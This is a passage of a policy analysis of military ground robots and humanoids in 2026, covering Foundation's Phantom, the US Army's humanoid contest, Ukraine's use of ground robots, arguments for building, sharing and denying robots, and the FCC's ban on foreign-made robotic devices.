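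Foundation plans to start early production of a stronger model, the Phantom MK-2, in early 2027, but it may not have the money. It missed its payroll on 30 October 2026. South Korea's Base Group was considering a $150 million investment, but the deal had not closed by late November (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea's Base Group Prepares a $150 Million Lifeline*). Some of Foundation's parts are Chinese, and the company is changing its supply to comply with a US ban on most new foreign-made humanoids.

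### The US Army's contest

The Army's xTechHumanoid contest is better evidence of what humanoids can do, because the Army judged the machines itself. It picked ten finalists from 103 company proposals, and nine demonstrated their technology at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia on 9 and 10 September 2026, according to the Army's account by Eleanor Kent.

Of the five winners, only IHMC entered a complete humanoid, called Alex. ACES Group and Hydroplane won with power systems, Ras Labs with touch sensors for robot fingertips, and Velocity Explorations with software that turns a commander's intent into actions for a robot.

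Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC, told Military Times that each item on the Army's wish list was beyond current technology. He said no robot can run at 28 miles (45 km) an hour while carrying 50 pounds (23 kg) and operating for 24 hours. His team mainly wanted Alex to walk unsupported at a reasonable pace and respond to commands.

In a video of the event, Alex walks through a field on voice commands, then through woods and over gravel while a person steers it by remote control. It digs with a small shovel but fails to pour the dirt into a bucket. It then collapses and is taken away on a gurney. One fall is weak evidence about humanoids in general, but IHMC had given this robot impact-resistant joints and ballistic protection for dangerous missions.

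Alex is also closely related to the Phantom. Foundation based the MK-1 on a Boardwalk robot called Alex, and IHMC was Boardwalk's research partner. The contest robot and the Phantom differ by only about 5 cm in height and 5 kg in weight, and they walk at similar speeds. They may well be versions of the same design. If so, the Phantom probably shares many of Alex's weaknesses.

The Army offered up to $1.25 million for follow-on work on humanoids. This is less than one forty-thousandth of the $54.6 billion the Pentagon requested for DAWG, so humanoids are still a very small experiment.

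### What holds humanoids back

Battery life is the most obvious limit. IHMC says Alex runs for more than two hours on a charge, a small fraction of the 24 hours the Army wanted. For the contest, Hydroplane scaled down a 10-kilowatt hydrogen fuel cell because a humanoid needs only a few kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. The company did not power a humanoid with the smaller cell. An army that used such cells would also have to bring hydrogen to the front. The Pentagon's working group on humanoids has made power one of its next projects.

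Humanoids also carry little. Alex can carry just over 15 kg and the Phantom MK-1 about 20 kg, roughly a tenth of a Ukrainian cargo robot's load. Foundation says the MK-2 can carry 91 kg, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2*. That would be a real improvement if the robot can do it outside a demonstration, though a heavier load will presumably drain the battery faster.

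A robot's hands need a sense of touch as well as fingers. People can feel a shovel slipping without looking at it, but a robot needs sensors, such as those made by Ras Labs, to detect the slip and software to tighten its grip. The Phantom MK-1 has five-fingered hands, but it failed to load mortar shells within 15 minutes during a visit in July 2026, according to Focal News.

Falls are a bigger problem for a humanoid than for a cart, which rarely tips over on a road. According to bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, about 20 motors move the Phantom, and a small fault can disable one of them. Mud, dust and rain add to the risk, and the MK-1 is not waterproof. If a robot cannot get up, its unit has to abandon an expensive machine or send soldiers to carry 80 kg under fire, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot.

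Radio links are likely to be weakest in tunnels and large buildings, where the human shape would be most useful. A humanoid that loses its signal can stop and wait, as a cart can, but it uses up its battery to stay standing. Ukraine's Lava regiment scanned its robot's route in advance, but an army usually cannot do the same inside an enemy-held building.

New tasks are also a problem. Foundation says its latest control system can learn a task from only 60 human demonstrations. That may be enough for moving a standard crate between two shelves, but it can't cover every combination of broken crates, rubble and darkness that a robot might face in war. Pathak himself says that working independently for long periods in unfamiliar places would require an AI model that understands the physics of the world "really well".

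### What a leased humanoid costs to use

The hourly cost of a $100,000 lease depends heavily on how long the robot works:

| Working pattern | Hours a year | Lease cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One two-hour charge a day, 250 days | 500 | $200 |
| Eight hours a day, 250 days | 2,000 | $50 |
| Twelve hours a day, every day | 4,380 | $23 |

The two longer patterns would need spare batteries or frequent charging, and few of today's humanoids would last a year at that pace. The figures also exclude the operator's pay, transport and any fee for a destroyed robot.

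A Ukrainian ground robot costs between $10,000 and $30,000, according to Small Wars Journal, so the money for a year's lease on a Phantom would buy three to ten of them. If each carried 200 kg a trip and made seven or eight trips before it was lost, together they would move roughly 4 to 16 tonnes. A Phantom MK-1 would have to survive 210 to 800 trips to move as much. The MK-2 would need about 46 to 176 trips, even if it could carry the 91 kg that Foundation claims.

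This comparison favors carts because supply runs over open ground are the job that suits them best, although Foundation itself promotes humanoids for supply. Carts cannot climb ladders, so for jobs that require it, the alternative to a humanoid is often a soldier. In those cases, $200 an hour would be cheap if the robot could do the job reliably.

### China and armed humanoids

China's army is researching humanoids, but its known purchases are small. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies and other documents for an investigation published in The Indian Express. In May 2025 the army sought to buy one humanoid, and in June 2026 it budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect training data. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology modelled six robots, possibly including humanoids, helping troops clear a building room by room, and assumed equipment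 that might be available in five to ten years. Reuters found no evidence that any operational Chinese unit had an armed humanoid.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Chinese state television showed a humanoid from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, crawling under obstacles, placing a dummy explosive charge and then gesturing to three robot dogs. In another scene, a humanoid copied the movements of a journalist in a motion-capture suit in real time. Norinco says its robot can also patrol by itself, but nobody has independently verified this. The performance looks better than Alex's, but state television could have cut any falls. The Next Web notes that France 24 exposed other footage, viral videos of a Chinese humanoid army, as AI-generated.

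According to The Next Web, no humanoid had fired a weapon in a conflict by mid-2026, and no credible report of one doing so had appeared by early December. Foundation says its Phantom humanoid can use pistols, shotguns and rifles, and the company has not ruled out building armed versions if the US military asks for them.

Pathak says humanoids could go to war as early as 2027 (Euronews, *When will humanoid robots go to war?*, 2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, launched a project called Army of Robots in September 2026 and wants a humanoid in combat within six months (YAC News, *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots*, 2026). Both men are seeking investors, and the Ukrainian analyst Yevhen Mahda dismisses Fedorov's project as a relaunch of one that failed in 2024, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno.

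People with less to gain from early deployment expect humanoid robots to take longer to be ready. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks humanoids could be practical on the battlefield in five to ten years. Giuseppe Loianno, a robotics professor at Berkeley, says the technology is a decade or more behind what the market expects.

### What would show that humanoids had become important

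Fedorov could meet his target with a single humanoid firing a rifle near the front, but that would not show that the robot was useful. Repeat orders would be much better evidence. If Ukrainian units bought humanoids on the Brave1 Market, lost them and bought more, the machines would almost certainly be doing something that carts could not. In the United States, the equivalent would be a production order for thousands of humanoids, with spare parts and trained crews.

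A large fall in price could bring this closer. Foundation estimates that its humanoids could cost less than $20,000 each if it built 500,000 of them, which is in the price range of a Ukrainian cargo robot. Armies are unlikely to order that many, but civilian industry might. The carmaker Hyundai plans to put more than 25,000 Atlas humanoids, made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, into its own and Kia's factories by 2028. If factory work makes humanoids cheap and sturdy, armies could adapt them, as they did with commercial drones. Chinese companies made about 95 percent of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, so many of the first cheap ones would probably be Chinese.

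## The case for building robots in quantity and supplying allies

Ukrainian commanders and ministers, the US defence secretary and several robot makers want armies to have far more robots, and many of them want allies to have more too. They give four reasons for building robots and two for sharing them, but not all of these reasons support buying the same kind. An army that mainly wants to protect its soldiers needs robotic supply carts, while one that wants to deter an invasion may need a million exploding drones.

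### Replacing people in the most dangerous work

The most common argument is that an army will lose fewer people if it sends robots instead of soldiers to carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded. Robots can do much of this work, and nobody dies if the enemy destroys one.

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in June 2026 that the more tasks robots perform, the more soldiers' lives can be saved (Censor.NET, *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions*). Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a unit of armed robots, made a similar point: "Robots do not bleed" (Kirichenko, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*). Sankaet Pathak, chief executive of the humanoid robot maker Foundation, calls taking over dangerous jobs the "highest net good" that robotics can achieve (eWeek, *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military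 Missions*, 2026), though his humanoids are not yet known to have replaced anyone at the front.

The number of lives robots have saved is much harder to establish, because nobody can count the deaths that would have occurred without them. President Zelensky claimed in April that robots had saved lives more than 22,000 times, once for every mission (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026, *‘Robots don’t bleed’*). This can't be right as a count of lives, because most soldiers who would have made those trips would have survived them. At October's pace of missions, one life per mission would come to about 377,000 a year, in an army of around one million.

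A better estimate would multiply the number of soldiers' trips that robots replaced by the chance of dying on each trip. Suppose that each of October's 31,398 missions replaced ten trips by soldiers carrying 25 kg each. At one death per 1,000 trips, robots saved about 310 lives that month; at one per 10,000, they saved about 30. Both figures may be too high, since soldiers would not have carried everything the robots did. In *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026), Lesia Bidochko reports that heavy aerial drones already bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most exposed positions. A ground robot sent there may replace an aerial drone rather than a soldier.

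According to Bidochko, Ukraine's General Staff estimated in 2024 that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent. That figure is the upper end of an estimate from a model, and the government did not pay for its first ground robots until November of that year. Ukraine could now test the model by comparing casualties in similar units before and after their robots arrived, although armies at war rarely publish such figures.

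Evacuations are better evidence because they involve particular people. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him back alive after a 64 km mission. According to LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets*, the Artan special operations unit says its robots rescued 45 soldiers in the summer of 2026, but the unit did not disclose how many robots it used or how many trips they made.

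The overall share of evacuations done by robot is disputed. UA.News' *Ukrainian military personnel are using ground-based robotic systems to set up barriers* says robots bring out about 90 percent of the seriously wounded in the 3rd Army Corps. For the whole army the share is at most 0.3 percent, a figure Colonel Ihor Plis of Ukraine's Medical Forces also gave Glavcom. Both figures could be true. Censor.NET reports that the corps' commander, Andrii Biletsky, says half of the army's ground robots work in his corps. The 600 or so people they evacuated in a year would be 0.3 percent of 200,000, a total so large that it probably includes many patients whom an ordinary vehicle could reach.

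Evacuation by robot can also harm the patient. Plis says a wounded soldier may wait several days for a robot and then, on most models, has to lie in the open, sometimes shooting at drones during the ride. Artem Yatsenko of the Hospitallers, a volunteer medical battalion, warns that a soldier who rides for hours with a tourniquet high on the thigh could lose the whole leg. Medics in an armoured vehicle could loosen or move the tourniquet. Robots are therefore most clearly worth using where a crew would probably be hit or could not get through.

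Supporters can reply that even without a national estimate, a commander knows when a robot has gone down a mined road instead of a driver. Bidochko proposes measuring how many hours of human exposure robots prevent, how many tonnes they deliver and how many wounded they bring back. Armies could collect those figures, though an hour on a quiet road is much less dangerous than an hour under Russian drones.

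### Helping a smaller army resist a larger one

Zinkevych told CNN that Ukraine will never have more soldiers than Russia and must get its advantage from technology. He said the goal was to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots in 2026. If Ukraine cannot match Russia's numbers and can replace machines more easily than people, as his argument assumes, it should let machines take as many of the losses as possible.

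One robot can do the work of several soldiers at the front. The Droid that reportedly held a position for 45 days covered ground that usually takes three to six soldiers, according to Fakti.bg's *Robots dont bleed*, citing The Telegraph. It left every two days for maintenance and supplies, and redeployment took about four hours. If it was away for only those four hours each time, the position was empty about 8 percent of the time.

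The saving in total personnel is smaller, because most robots still need an operator, and the Droid also had a crew about 4 km from the front. Until one person can run a team of machines in combat, as Anduril promises, robots mainly move people from trenches to control posts. That still helps an army short of recruits, because the operator survives when the enemy destroys the robot, as RAND points out, and can steer another the next day.

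Supporters also argue that cheap machines make a larger enemy spend more than the defender does. Their best examples come from aerial drones. In June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack Russian bombers and surveillance aircraft on their airfields. According to PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*, the drones cost at most $117,000 in total, and Ukraine said it damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. That figure excludes the trucks Ukraine smuggled into Russia to launch the drones, but the operation would have been very good value even at a hundred times the cost.

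On land, a robot often costs more than the weapon that destroys it. Ukrainian brigades have paid about $11,000 for an average ground robot, and a drone that costs $1,000 or less can destroy it. The head of the robot maker Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day, or $22,000 to $55,000 worth at that price. Ukraine accepts such losses because it values its soldiers more than the robots.

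Russia's ability to copy Ukraine's solutions is a bigger problem for this argument. PoliticsGeo favours Ukraine's approach but acknowledges that Russia copies the successful ones on a large scale and has the larger economy. Ukraine's systems also depend on imported parts, mainly from China. Since mid-2026, Russia has used new jammers against the satellite frequencies that many Ukrainian machines rely on.

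Supporters answer that Ukraine can adapt faster. Its operators, engineers and factories work closely together, so they can change a frequency or redesign a frame before Russia catches up. This seems true of ground robots so far. Bidochko counts at least 32 Russian models, at least 20 of them with confirmed use in combat, but far fewer missions than Ukraine's. Ukraine could lose this lead if Russia learns to adapt as quickly.

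The war in Ukraine is good evidence that cheap machines help a smaller army hold out. It does little to show that they would be enough on their own, because Ukraine also has artillery, air defences and Western aid. The lesson probably applies best to small states on Russia's border, which would fight close to their own workshops. An American force overseas would have to bring its spare parts, repair teams and communications with it.

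### Deterring attack with large stocks

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the United States to have large numbers of cheap weapons. He told an Army conference in October 2026 that the Pentagon would deal with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems that year and millions later (Military Times, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026).

The argument that such stocks deter attack is a version of what strategists call deterrence by denial. Governments rarely start wars in which they expect defeat or unbearable losses. An attacker could hope for a quick victory over a defender with a few thousand drones, which might run out in the first weeks, but would have little hope of one if the defender had millions and the factories to replace them. Because the machines are cheap, more governments can afford such a stock.

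If a rival builds just as fast, the ratio between the two sides does not change. Two countries with a million drones each are as evenly matched as two with a thousand each. Large numbers can then deter an attack only if the machines help the defender more than the attacker.

Small drones near the front probably help the defender, since an attacker has to move and drones make movement deadly. Long-range strike drones, however, could favor whoever attacks first. Ukraine's attack on parked bombers shows how much a surprise strike with cheap drones can achieve. If two rivals each had a million long-range drones, each might want to fire before it lost its aircraft or the drones themselves. A defender who wants a stable peace should therefore prefer short-range drones, interceptors and supply robots to a long-range arsenal of the same value.

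There is little evidence on whether large numbers of robots deter war, and most of it comes from aerial drones. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026 even though Iran had many drones and missiles. Gulf states fired as many as 1,430 Patriot interceptors in 39 days, according to an analysis by the think tank CSIS cited in Military Times' *‘Testing is now underway’* (2026). Iran could clearly make a war expensive, but this did not prevent one. However, the United States is far stronger than Iran, so large numbers might be a better deterrent between more equal rivals.

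Ukraine's drones have not had a proper test as a deterrent. Ukraine made only several thousand first-person-view drones in 2022, the year Russia invaded, and is projected to make five million in 2026. Both armies now use drones on a huge scale and keep fighting, but ending a war after such heavy losses is harder than deterring one that has not begun.

Stocks also go out of date quickly, and drones will not deter an enemy that has learned to jam them. Factories that can keep changing their designs would probably deter an enemy better than a very large stock of one model.

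### Building because rivals will

"We have to win this race," Eric Trump, Foundation's chief strategy adviser, said in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*. Pathak added that China was making strides on land and in the air. Both men profit if the Pentagon buys their robots, though that does not make their argument wrong.

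The argument has three premises:

1. Rivals are building military robots.
2. They would continue even if the United States stopped.
3. A country without robots would be in danger from rivals that had them.

If all three are true, a country that abstains gains little and takes a serious risk.

The first premise is true of drones and ground robots, which Russia uses in war and China has displayed. It is weaker for the humanoids that Foundation sells, since the Chinese army's known purchases of them are very small. The second premise is likely true if one country stops alone, but it is little guide to what rivals would do under an agreement that also bound the United States. The third depends on the country's other defenses, because jammers, interceptors and mines can also stop robots.

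Even if the premises hold, they justify only building enough robots for defence and learning how enemy robots work, not trying to win an arms race. In such a race, each side treats the other's purchases as a reason for its own, so neither has an obvious point at which to stop. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody knows in advance how many robots are enough, and that having too few would be worse than having too many. That is a reason to build more than the estimated need, though the margin might be modest if factories can expand quickly.

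A rival's robots may give a country a reason to build its own, but they do not give it a reason to arm a third country, so selling robots needs a separate justification. That justification depends partly on whether the buyer could get similar robots elsewhere. If it could, refusing the sale achieves little, while agreeing to it gives the seller some influence through spare parts and updates. If it could not, the sale gives the buyer a capability it would otherwise lack, and the seller has to justify providing it.

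The Gulf states that bought from Ukraine faced attacks by Iranian Shahed drones, and Ukraine had years of experience shooting down the same type. This is a better defence of the sales than the argument that someone else would sell if Ukraine did not.

### Sharing robots with allies

Supporters of sharing argue that an ally with its own robots can defend itself without waiting for rescue, and that building together makes each robot cheaper. President Zelensky hopes that Ukraine's "Drone Deals", its bilateral agreements on drones and other arms, will help guarantee the security of everyone involved. He said on 17 November 2026 that Ukraine had signed 11 of them and was preparing ten more, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Україна підписала 11 drone deal, ще 10 готуються до підписання*. The total was nine in July, according to LB.ua's *Radio Liberty* (2026), so progress has been slow. Zelensky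 asked partners to speed up the agreements they had already signed.

From the invasion until 2026, Ukraine effectively banned arms exports to keep weapons for its own soldiers. Ihor Matviyuk, head of the drone maker Aero Center Drones, spent months turning down foreign orders, according to Military Times' *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs* (2026). Under rules Zelensky announced in April, the Ukrainian army gets what it needs first and companies can export the rest. The US government bought an initial 1,000 Ukrainian P1-SUN drones that month. Ukraine also sent interceptor drones and pilots to the Middle East and signed defence agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to CBS News' *Ukraine and U.S. move toward landmark drone defense deal*.

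Much of the co-production goes the other way, with allies paying to make Ukrainian drones for Ukraine:

- Norway agreed in November 2025 to joint production, with a pilot line due in 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine, Norway to jointly produce drones starting in 2026* (2025).
- The Netherlands agreed the next day to production in both countries. EMPR's *Defense Collaboration* reports that the Dutch will buy the drones and pass them to Ukraine.
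- Britain agreed on 21 November 2026 to fund and build medium- and long-range strike drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *UK to produce 'middle strike,' long-range drones for Ukraine in Britain*.
- Germany agreed the same month to finance a joint venture that plans to make several thousand reconnaissance drones in 2027. UNN's *Ukraine and Germany launch joint production of reconnaissance drones* counts it as Ukraine's twelfth joint defence project, six of them with Germany.

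These are agreements rather than deliveries, and UNIAN's *The United Kingdom is funding the production of Ukrainian attack drones* notes that Britain and Ukraine did not disclose the models, quantities or first delivery dates.

The United States has moved more cautiously. In July 2026 it signed a statement of intent that lets Ukraine send it land, air and sea drones for testing, according to RFE/RL's *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation*. A Ukrainian company and an Oregon shipbuilder also plan to make MAGURA uncrewed boats in the United States and to cooperate on aerial and ground systems. A much larger production deal, which Zelensky values at $35 billion to $50 billion, was still unsigned that month, and in November he still hoped the United States would join the Drone Deals. Most of the recorded sharing involves aerial drones. The American tests and the shipbuilder's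 agreement also cover ground robots, but neither is an order for them.

Ukraine has a strong financial reason to supply its allies. It expected to be able to produce $55 billion worth of weapons in 2026 but had the money to buy only about $15 billion worth. Foreign orders could keep otherwise idle factories busy. But despite this spare capacity, Ukrainian soldiers may still need more robots than their government can afford, in which case allies would help Ukraine most by paying for robots that stay there.

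Whether common production lowers the price depends on how many factories share the work. Suppose a factory costs $10 million to set up and each robot then costs $8,000 in parts and labour. If the factory makes 1,000 robots, each costs $18,000. If it makes 10,000, each costs $9,000. But if ten allies each build their own factory and make 1,000 robots, each robot costs $18,000 again. Governments often want the jobs at home. Britain, for example, plans to award its own companies more than 80 percent of one £260 million package for drones and other equipment. Separate factories do have a military advantage, because Russia cannot easily bomb those in Britain or Germany.

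An ally also needs more than machines to defend itself. Ukraine sent pilots to the Middle East along with its interceptors, and Bidochko argues that robots are only isolated tools without shared data, trained operators and repair teams. A country that receives robots without these will still depend on its supplier in a war.

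## The case for denying robots to rivals and armed groups

A government can supply robots to its allies and still try to keep them from everyone else. Supporters of denial want their own country to keep building robots while slowing rival states and keeping robots from groups it can't deter. Governments usually do this by controlling what robot makers need from abroad, such as chips, motors, batteries and software. The best-known American measure of 2026, a ban on new foreign-made robots, instead restricts what Americans can buy.

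### Why a government would deny robots

Denying robots to a rival state mostly delays it. China, for example, can build its own even if other countries refuse to sell it parts. The delay is useful if those countries use it to build up their defences, but much less useful if the rival uses it to build its own factories, because the same refusal will not work again.

The case for denying robots to armed groups rests on the difficulty of deterring them. A victim can strike back at a state's cities, factories and leaders, but a group that hides among civilians offers few such targets, and a cheap drone may leave no sign of who sent it. Denial matters most for groups that hold no territory, because those that do can sometimes be deterred. The Houthis, who govern much of northern Yemen, agreed in May 2025 to stop attacking American ships after about seven weeks of US air strikes.

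Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the fullest case of this kind for advanced AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They want states to deter one another from a bid for AI dominance, mainly through the threat of sabotage, and to build up their own economies and armed forces with AI. Nonproliferation is the remaining part of the strategy, and its main targets are terrorists and other "rogue actors". It has three elements:

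- Governments should know where every high-end AI chip is, license its sale and stop smuggling. Chips could also have features that report their location or shut them down if someone moves them without permission.
- AI companies should guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief can copy them and run the model elsewhere.
- Developers should build in safeguards against malicious use and check the customers who want dangerous capabilities.

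The model for this is the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, on which rival powers cooperated because neither side wanted terrorists to have them. The strategy therefore supports denying robots to armed groups much more strongly than it supports denying them to China.

Robot hardware would be harder to control than the hardware for advanced AI. Only a few companies can make the best AI chips, while many make electric motors, batteries and cameras, mostly for civilian customers. A government could not track every motor the way it might track every high-end chip.

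Software is hard to protect too. An AI company can keep its weights in a guarded data centre, but a robot that finds its own way or its own targets carries its software into battle, where the enemy can capture it. Encryption may protect some of the software, but an army that loses thousands of robots a month gives its enemy many chances to extract a working copy.

Manufacturers can register buyers and build in safeguards that limit where a robot works or let them disable a stolen one remotely. But a foreign army would be foolish to rely on a robot that its maker can switch off, and the US government cites the same kind of remote access as a reason to keep foreign robots out.

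The stakes are also lower with robots. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about AI that could help a small group kill a very large number of people, so a single leak could be a disaster. One stolen ground robot cannot do harm on that scale, so a policy that makes robots more expensive and less common could be worthwhile even if rivals and armed groups still get many of them.

### Armed groups that already have drones

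Several armed groups and criminal organisations used explosive drones in 2025, and they got them in different ways.

The Houthis have a state sponsor, Iran. In July 2025, US Central Command announced that Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis had seized more than 750 tons of Iranian munitions and equipment, including hundreds of drone engines. The Houthis also look for commercial parts. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined hydrogen fuel cell components from an earlier shipment. Such fuel cells could let a drone fly much further than a battery does. Markings on the hydrogen tanks pointed to Chinese manufacturers, but they do not show that the companies knew who the final buyer was.

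Groups in Latin America rely more on drones that anyone can buy. In August 2025, at least 12 officers died when a police helicopter came down during an operation against coca growing in Antioquia, Colombia. The government said dissidents from the former FARC guerrillas had attacked it with a drone. In October, attackers used drones with explosives against a state prosecutors' building in Tijuana, Mexico. Mexican cartels have for years fitted small bombs to commercial drones, including models made for spraying crops. In the Sahel, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has attacked soldiers in Mali and Burkina Faso with small commercial drones.

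A navy can intercept a ship carrying engines from Iran to Yemen, but it can do very little about a farm drone that somebody buys in a shop and converts in a garage. For groups that get drones this way, the useful controls are routine ones, such as checks on large orders, registration of powerful models and police work on explosives, which are usually harder to buy than the drone.

These cases all involve aerial drones, so they are weak evidence that ground robots will spread the same way. An armed group that wants to attack a police station can fly a small drone over the fence. A ground robot would have to cross the streets, where people could see it and stop it. Ground robots would be more useful to a group that holds territory and has to supply a front line. Such a group could start with civilian machines, since a cargo robot needs little change to carry ammunition.

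### The American ban of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and communications equipment in the United States, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. The list names equipment that the US government considers an unacceptable security risk. It began in 2021 with Chinese companies such as Huawei, and the FCC has since added whole categories of products, including foreign-made drones in December 2025 and foreign-made routers in March 2026.

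According to the FCC's notice (2026), a group of agencies convened by the White House made the security judgement and sent it to the FCC in writing the day before. The law then required the FCC to add the robots.

#### Which robots it covers

To count as an advanced robotic device, a machine has to meet every part of a definition that Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* gives in full:

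- It can move on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a person, in response to commands or sensor data.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings.
- It can connect to a network at 200 kilobits per second or more, which is slow by modern standards.
- Software on the robot or elsewhere controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote command.

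Humanoid robots, robot dogs, and many robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers fit this definition. In August the FCC added that warehouse vehicles may count even if they only follow fixed paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). Cars, trains, aerial drones, underwater drones, medical devices and fixed factory arms do not count. Most foreign aerial drones were already on the list under a separate entry.

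The definition does not refer to weapons or to who picks the targets, so a Ukrainian cargo robot and a household vacuum cleaner could both meet it.

#### What makes a robot foreign

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65 percent of the cost of all its components, a test taken from US government purchasing rules. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029, according to *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), by the law firm Sidley. *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, gives 70 percent, but the purchasing rule that Sidley cites sets it at 75 percent.

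Suppose the components of a robot assembled in Ohio cost $20,000. The maker can spend just under $7,000 of that on foreign parts today and just under $5,000 from 2029. The robot can be designed abroad, and the foreign parts can come from any country. The limits do not cover parts sold separately, so an American company can still import a Chinese motor or battery.

#### Why only new models

The ban applies only to new models because the FCC enforces it by refusing to authorise equipment on the Covered List. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. Models that already have authorisation keep it. Shops can still import and sell them, and owners can still use them, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Robots that were already built on 28 July are banned if their model had not yet been authorised.

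Older models will gradually become outdated. The FCC's normal rules would have blocked even security updates, so on the same day it issued a waiver that allows certain software updates until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver does not cover hardware changes.

#### The exemptions

The ban does not cover federal purchases or use, so the US Army could still buy a Ukrainian ground robot unless other purchasing laws prevent it. For everyone else, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) can grant a "conditional approval" to a particular robot or a class of robots. Companies have to apply by 1 January 2028.

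An applicant must disclose its ownership and suppliers and submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. It must then report on the plan every quarter. The Pentagon can withdraw approval if the company has made false statements or does not follow the plan, according to National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters*.

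The first approvals came on 9 September, six weeks after the ban, for four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna (Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*). By late October the list also included a floor cleaner, several warehouse vehicles and a whole class of vehicles from T-Robotics of South Korea (Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals*, 2026), but neither these nor the mowers are obvious military robots.

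### The two reasons for the ban

The determination's two reasons are that the United States could come to depend on foreign suppliers and that someone could take over the robots remotely.

The worry about supply is that a hostile country could cut off robots, or the parts to repair them, once American industry depends on them. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, told NBC News that the government was acting early to avoid discovering in five or ten years that it was "too dependent on foreign-produced technology" (TAG24's *China threatens to take "countermeasures" against Trump's humanoid robot ban*). The worry is reasonable for humanoids, since Chinese companies made nearly all those shipped in 2025. A shortage of foreign lawn mowers seems less likely to endanger the country, unless a factory that makes mowers can switch to military robots in a crisis.

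For remote takeover, the determination relies on three published security reports, which The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) describes:

- Early in 2026, a researcher found a way into the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots. K&L Gates puts the number at up to 7,000.
- In 2025, researchers took full control of four models from the Chinese maker Unitree, two robot dogs and two humanoids, by exploiting flaws in their Bluetooth connection. The attack could spread from one robot to others nearby.
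- Another 2025 report found that anyone with the right digital key could control Unitree's Go1 robot dog through a remote-access service. K&L Gates describes the service as a possible pre-installed backdoor.

These reports are good evidence that some foreign robots have poor security. They do not show that any government has taken over a robot, and careless engineering could explain most of the findings. An American company can make the same mistakes, and the ban does not cover a robot with enough American parts, however poor its security is. Shops can still sell the flawed Unitree models if the FCC authorised them before 28 July.

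A better argument for a rule based on origin is that a hidden backdoor is hard to find by testing. A maker under pressure from its government could also add one in a later update, after the robot had passed its tests. This argument applies far more to a Chinese manufacturer than to a Swedish one.

### What an import ban cannot do

The ban protects American buyers and American supply, but it doesn't stop a rival from arming or reduce the number of governments and groups that have these robots. A Chinese company that can't sell a new humanoid in Ohio can still sell it to the Chinese army, to Russia or to a dealer who doesn't check where it will end up.

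The FCC's ban on foreign-made robots might weaken Chinese robot makers indirectly by reducing their sales. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70 percent from a year earlier after the FCC listed the drone maker DJI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. But those figures are for drones, and a company that loses American customers may look harder for military customers in China.

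American supporters of the ban on foreign-made robots want it mainly to help American companies grow. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates (*Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*). The determination behind the ban mentions "US military dominance" as one reason for a secure domestic industry (Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters*). The ban therefore does more to help the US build robots in quantity than to deny them to rivals and armed groups.

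The same is true of a proclamation on imported robots and industrial machinery that President Trump signed on 28 October 2026. It followed a Commerce Department investigation, which found that the United States relies on imports for most types of robots, machinery and parts, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). The proclamation mentions scouting, clearing mines and rescuing casualties as military uses of robots, according to The Hans India's *Trump orders talks on machinery imports*. It imposes no tariffs yet, but officials must negotiate with trading partners and report back within 180 days, by late April 2027. The president may then consider tariffs or quotas, which, unlike the FCC's ban, could apply to parts.

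### Export licences in the United States and China

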